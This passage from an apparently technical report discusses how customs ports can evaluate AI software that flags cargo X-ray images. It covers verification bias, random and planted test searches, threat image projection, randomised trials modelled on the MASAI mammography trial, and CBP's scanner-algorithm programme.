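Finer categories make the problem worse. Suppose the port divided the software-only flags evenly among ten cargo types, and the true rate of contraband was 1.1% in every type. In a typical year, the observed rate would fall below 1% by chance in three or four of the types, and the port would stop searching them for no good reason. Few ports could collect even this much data, which took nearly 7,800 searches in one year.

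The best-known attempt to learn such a rule for images comes from medicine. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that works with existing software and doesn't need the images. It uses the software's score, the clinician's reading and the confirmed diagnosis from each past case to estimate at which scores the clinician does better than the software. A setting controls how much sensitivity matters compared with false alarms. CoDoC typically accepts the software's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

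Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC on British mammograms with the usual practice of two readers plus a third opinion where needed. In one configuration, CoDoC cut the false-alarm rate from 3.9% to 3.1% with slightly higher sensitivity, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by about two-thirds. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it helped with three of the five software products tested. For the other two, they showed that no rule based on the score could have significantly improved the results. A port may likewise find that neither the software nor the officer is clearly better on any kind of load, in which case a routing rule would not help.

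All of these tests used historical records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, write that training typically needs only a few hundred examples, but 500 randomly chosen scans at the example port would include about one with contraband. The British training set had 243 confirmed cancers among 12,169 cases. At 120 finds a year, the port would need about two years to collect that many positives, and most would be items its officers already know how to spot.

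Dvijotham and colleagues also point out that when there are few positive cases, many different cut-offs fit the past equally well, and some of them will do badly on new cases. They therefore smooth the estimates, so that each one also uses data from cases with similar scores, and they choose the amount of smoothing on a separate set of cases. A port could do something similar with cargo types by moving each type's figure towards the overall average, and moving it further when the type has few finds.

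Other methods fill in missing expert verdicts. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a model on a small set of cases with expert verdicts to predict where the expert errs, then applies the predictions to the rest. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) starts from a few past decisions per expert. Its simulated experts were always right on most categories of image, and a port should expect its officers' errors to be much less regular. Both methods also assume that the correct answers for the training images are known, which is the information a port lacks most.

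Officers' accuracy also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose false-alarm rate on mammograms was about 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. Their own system adjusts to such changes by tracking whether the expert's recent answers were right, and it did better than a fixed rule in tests with simulated experts. At a port, search results arrive too slowly and too rarely for that. If officers' logged false alarms rise towards the end of a shift, shorter shifts or an extra break would be a simpler remedy.

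For most ports, a sensible first routing rule would cover two or three broad cargo types and only add searches. Before using the rule, the port should test it on months of data not used to set it. The port should also keep sending a random share of images to both readers, regardless of the rule, so that it can keep measuring how well each one does on the loads assigned to the other.

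## Estimating the contraband that both missed

Under the "either" rule, the example port releases 91,990 items without a search, and 24 of them contain contraband. A real port wouldn't know about those 24, because it rarely opens an item that neither the officer nor the software flagged. If it calculates error rates from its searches alone, it leaves out the contraband that both missed, and both look better at finding contraband than they are. Statisticians call this verification bias.

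| Items the port searches | Officers' apparent sensitivity | Software's apparent sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every item (the true figures) | 60% | 70% |
| Items that either marked | 68% | 80% |
| Items that officers marked | 100% | 70% |
| Items that the software flagged | 60% | 100% |

If only one reader's marks decide what gets searched, that reader's calculated sensitivity is 100%, because that reader marked every item found. The other reader's calculated sensitivity is correct here only because the table assumes that the two readers' errors are independent. If officers and software have 104 finds in common instead of 84, a port that searches only the officers' referrals will calculate a sensitivity of 87% for the software.

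By contrast, false-alarm rates calculated only from searched items make officers and software look worse than they are. Among the 7,834 clean items searched under the "either" rule, officers marked 38% and the software 64%, although their true false-alarm rates are 3% and 5%. Ports can get close to the true rates by dividing false alarms by all scans instead, because nearly all scanned items are clean.

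### Correcting for items nobody searched

Begg and Greenes developed the standard correction for medical tests, where doctors are more likely to do a biopsy after a positive result. A port can apply it by sorting scans into groups according to who marked them, and assuming that the unsearched items in each group contain contraband as often as the searched ones:

estimated contraband in a group = items in the group × finds ÷ searches in the group

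Suppose the example port searches every item that both the officer and the software flagged, half of those only the officer flagged, a quarter of those only the software flagged, and 1,000 random items that neither flagged.

| Who marked the item | Items | Searches | Finds | Estimated contraband |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer and software | 234 | 234 | 84 | 84 |
| Officer only | 2,880 | 1,440 | 18 | 36 |
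| Software only | 4,896 | 1,224 | 14 | 56 |
| Neither | 91,990 | 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 92 |

The random searches would find nothing in about three years out of four. In such a year, the uncorrected sensitivities are 88% for the officers and 84% for the software, which puts them in the wrong order. The correction gives 68% and 80%, which is the right order, but both figures are still too high because the estimate for the last group is zero. In a year when the random searches turn up one item, the estimates drop to 45% and 52%. The method is right on average, but one find more or less in the last group changes the estimates a lot.

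The same correction can be made by weighting. Each searched item counts for one divided by its chance of being searched, so a find from the group searched at 25% counts as four. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, tested several such methods on simulated patients. Of those who tested positive, 80% had a follow-up, compared with 40% of those who tested negative. At those rates, a test with a true sensitivity of 60% appears to have about 75%. The corrections removed nearly all of this error in samples of 1,000. In samples of 200, with about 20 patients ill, the corrected estimates for a test with 90% sensitivity were 6 to 10 points too low on average.

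The correction assumes that, within each group, nothing else that points to contraband affects which items the port searches. Tip-offs break this assumption. If officers search 20 trucks from the "neither" group because of tip-offs and find contraband in 5, the formula estimates that 23,000 of the group's trucks contain contraband. The port should count those finds but extrapolate only from random searches. It can also split the groups further by other reasons for searching, such as a dog's reaction or a document check, if it has recorded them. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does this for breast cancer tests, where imaging and clinical information influenced who had a biopsy.

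No formula can replace searches in the group that both the software and the officer cleared. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) extended the method to three screening tests for prostate cancer in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because a separate computer program had spotted a lesion. The correction therefore had to estimate cancer among the other 220 from one untypical case. Day and colleagues repeat the advice to verify a random share of those who test negative.

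### Random searches of cleared items

A port that searches 1,000 randomly chosen cleared items and finds nothing may still be missing more items with contraband than it catches. By a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the share of cleared items with contraband is 3 ÷ n after n searches without a find, or 0.3% here. Applied to 91,990 items, that limit would allow about 276 with contraband, compared with the 176 the port finds in a year.

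To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missed items, the port would need about 11,500 random searches. At two hours each, they would take 23,000 hours, compared with 16,000 for all the searches the "either" rule already requires. The port would expect to find three items, and from that it could conclude only that it misses between 5 and 70 a year.

Sampling more heavily from images that scored just below the alarm threshold helps estimate how much contraband both the software and the officers missed. The first row of the next table covers cleared images that the software would have flagged at a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 5%. The table's figures come from the signal detection model.

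| Cleared images | Number | With contraband | Searches per find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the threshold | 4,849 | 9 | 540 |
| All others | 87,141 | 15 | 5,800 |

In the first group, about 1,600 searches give a 95% chance of at least one find. The port can use the results to check whether its threshold is too high and to give its developers examples of near misses, but the results provide no information about the other 15 items. To estimate the total, the port must also keep searching low-scoring images. The most efficient plan makes the number of searches in each score band proportional to the number of images times the square root of the share with contraband. If the model holds, this gives the same precision as random sampling with about 45% fewer searches, but it still requires thousands.

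The port could reduce the cost further by scanning the sampled items from a second angle or checking them with a sniffer dog instead of unloading them. These checks find less contraband than unloading does, so the port will underestimate its misses unless it corrects for this. If the checks detect half of the contraband, the uncorrected estimate will be half the true figure.

### The COMPEX programme

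The United States has a programme of this kind for private vehicles. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes Compliance Examination (COMPEX), in which a computer randomly selects vehicles that CBP officers have already cleared. Officers then put them through a standard set of secondary checks, and any violation they discover is one that the normal inspection missed. CBP uses the results to estimate how many major violations it catches:

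interception rate = major violations found ÷ (major violations found + rate in the random sample × travellers not referred)

Major violations include drug arrests, seizures of prohibited weapons and some immigration offences. GAO left out the estimated interception rates because DHS considered them sensitive, but reported that CBP's target was below its actual rate in every year from fiscal 2015 to 2018. The interception rate can't be inferred from the published figure that over 99% of vehicles had passengers who complied with the law. If 0.2% of vehicles carried drugs and CBP caught none of them, compliance could still be 99.8%.

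In fiscal 2018, 104 million passenger vehicles entered by land, so CBP could draw a sample so large that, according to GAO, its annual national estimates have practically no sampling error. CBP considered a similar programme for cargo vehicles but decided against it. Officials explained that violations are rarer in commercial vehicles, so the sample would have to be large, and that each inspection takes longer. The example port's figures support their explanation. A customs administration could still pool random searches from many ports over several years, or restrict them to one kind of cargo where it suspects many misses.

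Random programmes also depend on officers following the procedure. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found that inspectors running COMPEX and a similar immigration programme did not always choose the sample as the guidance required or search thoroughly enough, so the statistics might be unreliable. An officer who skips a truck because it is awkward to unload removes from the sample the kind of load that might hide contraband. A computer should therefore select the scan numbers, and the port should record every selected item that officers did not search.

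The estimates also have to reach the people who need them. In its 2017 border security report, DHS said it had no method for estimating undetected major infractions, although CBP was already estimating them through COMPEX. CBP officials said this was probably due to a miscommunication, and DHS added the estimate the following year.

### What the overlap reveals

A port that uses the "either" rule can estimate the total from the finds that its officers and software share. Ecologists count fish in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. At the example port, officers find 84 of the software's 140 finds, or 60%. If they find 60% of all contraband, then their 120 finds imply a total of 200:

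estimated total = officer finds × software finds ÷ shared finds = 120 × 140 ÷ 84 = 200

The port has found 176 of these, so the method estimates that the officer and the software both missed 24, which matches the true number. The method doesn't require random searches, but the officer's verdict must be recorded before the software's flag appears. An officer who has seen the flag will agree with the software more often, which makes the estimate too low.

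The formula also requires the two readers' errors to be independent. Shared blind spots make the readers agree more, which lowers the estimate of what both missed. With 104 shared finds, the estimated total is 162. The port has found 156 items and would conclude that it misses about 6, when it actually misses 44. The usual margin of error is about 6 items either way, so the port would be confident that the total is below 170, when it is 200.

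Estimating the total separately for easy and difficult loads can reduce the error that arises when officers and software tend to miss the same items. Suppose there are 100 contraband items in easy loads, where officers find 90% and the software 95%, and 100 in difficult loads, where they find 30% and 45%. Officers find 120 items in total and the software finds 140. If their finds are independent within each type of load, 99 are shared, and a single calculation estimates a total of 170 items. Separate calculations give 100 for each type, for the correct total of 200. This works only if the difficult loads can be identified from the log, for instance because it records how much of each image was dark.

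The estimate leaves out contraband that X-rays can't show. If smugglers sent another 50 packages behind steel that the scanner can't penetrate, both readers would miss them and the estimate would stay the same. A port should therefore usually treat the result as a minimum. But the estimate can be too high when officers and software are good at finding different things. For example, if the two together found all 200 packages at a port but only 60 were found by both, the formula would give 280.

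### Inserted images

Threat image projection (TIP) avoids the shortage of known cases by creating artificial ones. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item into a real scan and records whether the screener notices. Many airports use it to show screeners threats more often, give them regular feedback and measure their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum TIP score to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

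The main advantage for a port is that the officer and the software can both read the same test images. If 200 images contain inserted contraband, the officer and the software should miss about 24 of the same images if their errors are independent, and about 44 with the larger overlap. The margins of error are about 9 and 11 images, so a test of this size is usually enough to distinguish the two cases. Reading the images takes about seven hours at two minutes each, compared with thousands of hours for random searches. The port has to insert the item before the software analyses the image, and cancel the resulting referral before anyone unloads a truck.

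The result applies only to the kinds of contraband in the image library and the loads that received them. It also depends on whether the inserted images look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible fault or showed an unlikely scenario. Typical faults were a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or one that floated at an odd angle among neatly packed things. An unlikely scenario might be a gun lying on top of a small purse.

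Screeners at that airport normally found 88% of the inserted items. If they always found the unrealistic third, they found only about 82% of the rest. A port that overestimates sensitivity in this way will underestimate what it misses. If a port finds 120 items and its true sensitivity is 60%, the total is 200, but using a test score of 75% would give an estimate of 160.

These ratings don't show how often screeners on duty recognise an insertion, because the raters knew that every image contained one, had just spent an hour learning about the possible faults, and could call up a frame around the item. However, an earlier study that Riz à Porta and colleagues cite reported that screeners recognised some TIP images because they looked artificial.

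Screeners found faults or unlikely scenarios in 65% of the images where an item was inserted among loose things in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it was inserted into a bag. Within bags, such problems were less common when the item was harder to see. Mixed cargo might hide signs of insertion as well as bags do, while a uniform load could make them visible. In a transmission image of cargo, the inserted item has to darken whatever it overlaps by the right amount, and should almost disappear behind dense goods.

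Software may detect traces of the insertion that people can't see, such as a slight change in image noise around the object. The airport study didn't test this. The risk is greatest if developers trained the software on inserted images, because it may have learned to recognise the insertion instead of the contraband. A port can check by inserting harmless objects in the same way. In 200 such images, software with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise about 10 alarms. If it raises 40, it is probably reacting to the insertion, and its score on inserted contraband can't be used to estimate how much real contraband it misses. The same test works for officers.

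### Planted test items

Covert tests with real objects avoid the problem of artificial images. A test team hides a package of imitation drugs in a truck and drives it through the port. This tests the scanner, the software, the image reviewer, the booth officer and the search team together, and the test team can use the log to find which of them failed.

Running enough tests is difficult. GAO's counts total 48 covert tests of scanning equipment at US land ports from fiscal 2013 to 2018. The largest group was 33 tests at six ports in 2018. If 60% of those had succeeded, the margin of error would have been plus or minus 17 percentage points, even before accounting for differences between the ports. DHS withheld the actual results. GAO also found that CBP's comprehensive assessments covered only 78 of its 213 land-port tests of all kinds, and recommended that CBP conduct such assessments periodically.

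With so few tests, a port should concentrate on what TIP simulates worst, such as very dense cargo and modified vehicle structures. It could also plant some items that are in its TIP library. If officers find 80% of the inserted packages but only half of the same packages when they are physically hidden in similar loads, the TIP score overstates detection. Test vehicles and drivers should change often, since officers will soon recognise a truck that repeatedly carries hidden items.

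### Seizures further inland and intelligence

Police sometimes find contraband that has already passed through the port, and the stored record then shows whether the software flagged it. If the example port searches only what its officers mark, 80 contraband items get through. The software will have flagged 56 of them if errors are independent and 36 with the larger overlap. If police later recover 20 of the 80, about 14 of those should have been flagged in the first case and 9 in the second. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish the two possibilities reliably, but several years of cases might be enough.

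Inland police seizures are a biased sample of what the port missed. Police are more likely to recover large loads and shipments from gangs they already watch. Someone may also have loaded the seized goods after the scan. A fall in inland seizures may mean that the port is catching more, or that the police are looking elsewhere.

Intelligence received before the scan can be more useful. If a tip-off names a container, the port can have an officer who doesn't know about it read the image in the normal queue, while colleagues prepare to search the container whatever the officer decides. If 30 such containers prove to hold contraband, the port can estimate the officers' sensitivity to within about 18 percentage points, and the software's sensitivity as well, with little extra work. These estimates apply to smugglers whom informants know about.

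Estimates of the total drug flow are too crude to judge how well a port performs. According to GAO, DHS calculates a "cocaine seizure effectiveness rate" by dividing the cocaine seized at land ports by the estimated flow. But the White House drug policy office can't estimate the flow through land ports alone, so DHS uses the flow into the country by all routes. The rate could therefore fall just because smugglers switched to boats.

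### Software that learns only from its own searches

Undetected contraband also affects the next version of the software. If developers train it only on searched items, it learns only from images that officers or an earlier version found suspicious. If both miss a new hiding place, officers don't search it, so it never appears in the training data as contraband and the next version misses it too. More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a theoretical paper on insurance, shows that always investigating the most likely cases can prevent a model from learning the true pattern of fraud. It proposes a randomised rule that favours likely cases but gives others some chance of being investigated.

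*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on several years of import declarations from four unnamed African countries. Officers there had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew the outcome even for items a model would have passed. They simulated a customs office that could inspect only 10% of imports (2% in country M) and retrained its model on the inspection results. Some versions inspected only the items the model rated most likely to be fraudulent, and others set aside a share of inspections for randomly chosen items, which researchers call exploration.

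The scores below are for the last six months of each simulation. A score of 1 means the highest hit rate possible with that number of inspections.

| Country | Share of imports with fraud | All inspections random | No exploration | Best share for exploration | Score at best share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 8.2% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.45 |
| C | 1.7% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 20% | 0.30 |
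| N | 4.1% | 0.10 | 0.87 | None | 0.87 |
| M | 1.6% | 0.02 | 0.96 | None | 0.96 |

In country T, the model without exploration eventually chose no better than chance, because trade there had changed a great deal while the model kept selecting what it had already learned to flag. In countries N and M, where patterns were more stable, each random inspection was a small loss.

Mai and colleagues also built a system that sets the share automatically, based on how much new declarations differ from recent ones and whether the hit rate is falling. Among importers new to country T, it secured 13.2% of the revenue at stake, compared with 1.1% without exploration. In country M, it scored 0.87, below the 0.96 of the model that never explored.

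A port shouldn't copy the 10% or 20% random share for image software, because contraband is much rarer than false declarations. Country T had about 830,000 imports a year, so reserving a tenth of its inspections for random selection would have revealed nearly 700 frauds annually. If the example port reserves 200 of its 2,000 searches for random items, it gives up about 4 of its 107 finds and can expect one random find every five years, which is too few for software to learn a new hiding place.

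A port therefore has to choose its exploratory searches more selectively. It could search loads whose images score just below the threshold, loads unlike anything in the training data and loads from companies that have never been searched, plus a small random share to catch what these choices miss. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) discusses a more aggressive version, in which the cases the model rates least likely get the highest chance of selection. It warns that exploration is costly and that this version places more of the burden on people with low scores. At a port, those would mostly be honest traders with ordinary cargo, so it makes sense to limit how often any one company is selected for an exploratory search.

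Low-risk traffic needs some searches even when the software isn't being retrained, because the risk can change. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017) recommends continuing to inspect some passengers its models rate as low-risk, partly for this reason. For rare contraband, though, the port will have to get most of its new training examples from inserted images, planted items, inland seizures and other countries' finds. It should keep some of these for testing only, because the software will score misleadingly well on images it was trained on.

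## Testing the combination before and after it goes live

A port can first test new software on stored images that the developers did not use to train it. Four more tests can follow, each closer to real work than the one before. The early tests are cheap and can rule out weak software before it affects any traffic, so a port should run the tests in this order.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
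| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored images | Whether the software recognises known contraband, and how often it flags ordinary cargo | How officers react, or how the software does on contraband nobody found |
| Shadow mode | How often the software flags current traffic, how fast it is and when it fails | How officers react |
| Reader study | Whether the same officers do better with flags than without | How officers behave when contraband is rare |
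| Randomised live trial | The effect on real finds, searches and delays | The total missed, or a small effect unless the trial is huge |
| Gradual release | Whether the results hold in other lanes and seasons | What officers would have done alone, unless some images stay without flags |

### Stored images held back from training

A port should pick its test images by date and by shipment, not at random. If officers scanned the same trailer twice and the developers trained the software on one image, it may do well on the other just because the two are nearly identical. Testing on the most recent months also shows how well the software works on goods and hiding places that appeared after its training.

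Sensitivity takes much longer to measure than the false-alarm rate. With 200 contraband images, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 ordinary images, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of about 0.4 points. The example port would need 20 months to collect the contraband images and about five weeks to collect the ordinary ones.

The port should run this test itself. It should also keep a second set of images for the final decision only, because the score on the first set becomes less trustworthy each time a vendor sees the results and adjusts the software.

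Small tests on staged images are weak evidence. Workshop slides by Forrest include firearm tests on four scanner models, in which software detected 14 of 15 staged examples. Even if those examples were typical of real smuggling, the true detection rate could be from 68% to nearly 100%. The test also produced one false alarm, which a port can't use to estimate the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

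### Shadow mode

CBP has found that good test results elsewhere may not hold at the border. According to GAO, newly installed scanners failed their acceptance tests at crossings because the factory tests hadn't allowed for extreme heat, sand and wind. Software can also fail on site, for example when a detector is badly calibrated or a declaration arrives after the truck.

In shadow mode, the software runs on live images but officers don't see its output. One month at the example port gives about 8,300 scans, enough to measure the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point. The month also shows whether results arrive before trucks reach the booth. The "semi-operational" tests that Dutch Customs planned for 2023 may have been similar.

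Shadow mode also helps measure the overlap between officers and software, because officers decide without the software's help. In six months, officers find about 60 items. The software should have flagged about 42 of these if their errors are independent, and about 52 with the larger overlap used earlier. This difference is usually large enough to tell the two cases apart.

Contraband that the software flags but officers miss is harder to count. Over the same six months, the software flags about 2,450 items that officers pass, and 28 of those contain contraband if the software's errors are independent of the officers'. If nobody searches these items, the port can't measure what the software would add. Searching a random 500 of them would take 1,000 hours and uncover contraband in about 6.

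A port also has to decide in advance what happens if the software marks an obvious gun. Letting the truck go to protect the experiment would be hard to defend. The port could show a supervisor only the highest scores and let them order a search once the officer's verdict is final. The log should record that the supervisor ordered the search because of the software's score, so that nobody credits the find to the officer.

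### Reader studies

In a reader study, each officer reads every image twice, once with flags and once without, several weeks apart. Half of the officers start with flags and half without, so that practice or memory doesn't favour either condition. Comparing each officer's two sets of readings removes the effect of differences in skill between officers. With 20 officers, 200 images and two minutes per reading, the study takes about 270 hours of officer time.

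The port should use the software's actual output on these images, including its misses and misplaced boxes. If the vendor selected its best flags, the test would show only how officers respond to good advice.

The study's main weakness is that its images have to contain far more contraband than real traffic. If 100 of the 200 images contain contraband, software with the example port's error rates raises 70 correct flags and 5 false ones. That makes 93% of flags correct, compared with 2.7% in real traffic, so officers in the study have much more reason to follow them. Using 20 contraband images among 1,000 lowers the share of correct flags to 22%, but each officer then needs about 67 hours to read the images.

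A reader study is therefore better for choosing between displays or instructions, or for learning which kinds of contraband officers miss even when the software flags them correctly, than for predicting how many extra finds officers will make at a port.

### Live trials that leave the choice to chance

If a port switches the software on in January and compares that year with the previous one, it can't separate the software's effect from changes in traffic, staffing or intelligence. In a randomised trial, a computer randomly selects where officers see the software's flags and where they don't, so these other influences affect both groups about equally.

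The port can randomise whether the software is on by image, shift or lane. Randomising by image gives the most precise comparison, but officers must be able to see when the software is off. Otherwise, they may take the absence of a box as a sign that the image is clean. Officers who get used to flags may also read images less carefully when the software is off, which would make the software look better than it is.

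Randomising by shift gives officers time to settle into one way of working. If the example port ran three shifts a day, it would have about 1,100 a year, with about 90 scans in each. The analysis has to account for scans in the same shift sharing officers and traffic. For example, if a gang sends four trucks in one night, all four fall in the same half of the trial.

Comparing lanes with and without automated flags is the simplest test to set up, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because a lane for trusted traders carries different cargo from the one next to it. The port should randomly choose each week which lanes have flags.

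Randomisation also partly solves the problem of undetected contraband. The port still won't know how much it missed, but both halves should contain about the same amount of contraband. If one half produces 20% more finds, its sensitivity is probably about 20% higher, whatever the total was. This works only if search teams are equally thorough in both halves, so they shouldn't know which half an item belongs to.

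A live trial may have to run for years to detect an improvement. Having a second officer read flagged images that the first officer passed should raise yearly finds from 120 to 154. If half the traffic got this second reading for a year, the expected result would be 77 finds in that half and 60 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the trial would need about 370 items with contraband in each half, which would take nearly four years. For the arrangement that added only 8 finds a year, it would take about 60 years.

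Four ports like the example port could answer the first question in about a year if they ran the trial together. Using inserted test images would be faster still. About 115 in each half would be enough to detect a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 77%, although such images have the limits described earlier.

None of the accounts of customs software discussed so far reports a randomised comparison of officers working with and without flags, though an administration may have run one without publishing it.

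### MASAI, a model from breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is a good example from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading of their mammograms, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

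In the standard group, two radiologists read each image. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each image a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. This cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

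| Result | With software | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with the software, with a 95% range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed. But that range includes no change, so the fall could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes the fall to the software, which the trial can't show.

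The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with the software and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with the software. Without it, many of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light after the follow-up ended, or never.

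A port could copy the trial's random assignment and the limit set in advance. The trial isn't evidence for letting software clear images alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The saving in work wouldn't carry over to most ports either, because Swedish screening started with two readers per image. A port that starts with one would have to add readings for the high-scoring images.

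Customs also lacks the cancer trial's follow-up. Researchers can count many missed cancers because symptoms often lead doctors to find them later, but a missed packet of cocaine normally reaches its buyer without customs knowing. A customs trial therefore has to compare finds between its two halves and estimate misses from test items and random searches.

MASAI's size gives an idea of what this would take. The figures above imply about 775 known cancers in its two groups, close to the 740 contraband items the example port would need for its own trial. But cancer was nearly four times as common among the women as contraband is at the port.

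### What to measure before accepting the software

Before a trial starts, the port should write down which results would justify keeping the software. The next table compares three arrangements described earlier, assuming that errors are independent, each reading takes two minutes and each search takes two officer hours.

| Measure, per year | Officers alone | Second officer reads flagged images that the first passed | Software clears low-scoring images |
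| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds | 120 | 154 | 114 |
| Finds per 100 searches | 3.9 | 4.7 | 11 |
| Finds per 1,000 officer hours | 13 | 15 | 38 |
| Hours that clean items spend in searches | 6,000 | 6,300 | 1,800 |
| Items with contraband missed | 80 | 46 | 86 |

Letting the software clear images gives by far the best results per search and per hour and delays clean traffic least, but it misses more contraband than officers working alone. A port should therefore set a minimum sensitivity first, then use the ratios to choose among the arrangements that meet it. It might still accept the third arrangement if it used the 6,500 officer hours saved to find more than the 6 lost items in some other way. A real port has to estimate the last row by sampling because it can't get it from its records.

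Delay should include the time the software takes. If every truck waits 20 seconds for a result, trucks at the example port lose about 560 hours a year in total, even if the software never raises a false alarm.

The trial should also measure finds by number of cases as well as by weight. Sabatino told Congress that large-scale scans led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds of narcotics in fiscal 2025. The Laredo truck described at the beginning carried nearly 2,000 pounds, so that one load equaled almost 2% of that year's total. A few such loads could make either half of a trial look better if finds were measured only by weight.

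Draft legislation in the U.S. Senate on CBP pilot projects would have CBP judge cost-effectiveness by improved detection, more efficient inspections, shorter waits and total cost, including maintenance and changes to infrastructure.

CBP's own programme measures wouldn't have been enough for such a decision. DHS guidance treats such measures as a system's most important requirements, but GAO found that CBP had defined only one of the three, a target that scanners be available 95% of the time. In fiscal 2024, just over half of the large scanners met that target, and average availability was 90%.

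Benedict told Congress that CBP had agreed to define performance indicators in new contracts. Contracts for image software should include sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate, and CBP should measure it.

### Gradual release with a rule for stopping

After a successful trial, the port can introduce the software in one lane or for one type of cargo, then extend it every few months. A random tenth of images should remain unflagged so that the port can still compare results with and without flags.

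The port should also fix the results that would make it stop. For the example port, using the second-officer arrangement, the rules might be:

- Pause and investigate if the software flags more than 128 items in a normal week of about 1,920 scans. It should flag about 99, and chance alone would take it past 128 only about once in ten years.
- Pause if officers working with the software find fewer than 30 of the 50 test items inserted in a month. They should find about 38.
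- Return to the previous arrangement if waits for clean trucks exceed an agreed limit for two weeks running.
- If the port later lets software clear images alone, suspend this for a type of cargo on the day a weapon or a hidden person turns up in a cleared item.

The limits for the first two rules are deliberately far from the expected values. A port that checks its figures every week and reacts to every result with a 1-in-20 chance of being a coincidence would stop two or three times a year for no reason.

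A stopping rule works only if the port can go back to having officers read the images the software has been clearing. If the software has been clearing 69,860 images a year, officers would need about 2,330 extra hours a year to read them, or 1.3 full-time posts. A port that has cut those posts will be under pressure to keep the software running whatever the rule requires. The port should therefore keep the staff at least until the release is complete.

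### The US programme since 2022

The US has been working on software for its scanners for years, and several of these stages are visible in that work. Forrest describes how Sandia National Laboratories developed anomaly detection for the multi-energy portals that scan trucks, using images of ordinary traffic, images of threats and synthetic images. The work included about five weeks of collecting data by hand at three ports. Sandia considered the algorithm complete around March 2022.

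Later that year, CBP planned a pilot in which vendors would develop software on about a million images of trucks and cars. FedScoop reports that they were to do this in a sandbox, a separate and secure test environment. One planned algorithm would check whether a truck or trailer was empty, which is a sensible first task because port staff can verify the answer with little effort.

At the rough rate suggested earlier for passenger portals, one seizure per 20,000 scans, a million ordinary images would include only about 50 known seizures. That is too few to measure sensitivity properly, so CBP would have to add images from past seizures or staged tests.

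CBP then set out its requirements in DHS's *Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work (SOW)* (2023). Vendors must report the numbers of correct flags, false alarms, misses and correctly passed items for every model, which is enough to calculate sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. They must also explain which contraband or parts of a vehicle each algorithm handles best, and return all images and labels when the contract ends, which CBP could use to test the next vendor.

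The weak point is CBP's standard, which asks for a high rate of correct flags "and/or" a high rate of correctly passed clean vehicles, without setting a number for either. Under a literal reading, software that never flags anything would meet the standard, because it passes every clean vehicle. Vendors also supply the counts themselves, so CBP needs its own test images to check them.

In 2023, CBP awarded three contracts to develop algorithms and a fourth for independent review of systems and design, according to GAO. Another DHS office awarded two more for detecting nuclear and radiological threats. In September 2025, GAO still described the programme responsible for the algorithms as in the early stages of evaluation.

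In January 2026, FedScoop quoted Sabatino as saying that AI was helping automate image analysis and reducing the time officers spent on it. She gave no figures for the time saved or the effect on detection. The budget suggests that connecting the scanners has taken priority. GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* lists $137 million in fiscal 2026 for the scanning platform and $1 million for AI to speed up cargo truck processing.

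At the end of April 2026, CBP went back to industry with the request described earlier. MeriTalk reports that CBP wanted modular algorithms that would run inside its existing systems, not complete data platforms. Modules should make testing easier, because CBP could withdraw one bad algorithm and keep the rest. It would still have to test the algorithms together, since their false alarms add up.

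CBP's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) sought only information, with replies due by 30 May, and offered no contract. On 28 May, a CBP official said the agency was already building AI models into its scanning systems. On 23 June, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to CBP's commissioner that the request was a positive step but not sufficient, according to MeriTalk's *Hassan Presses CBP Commissioner on Delays in NII Technology Deployment*.

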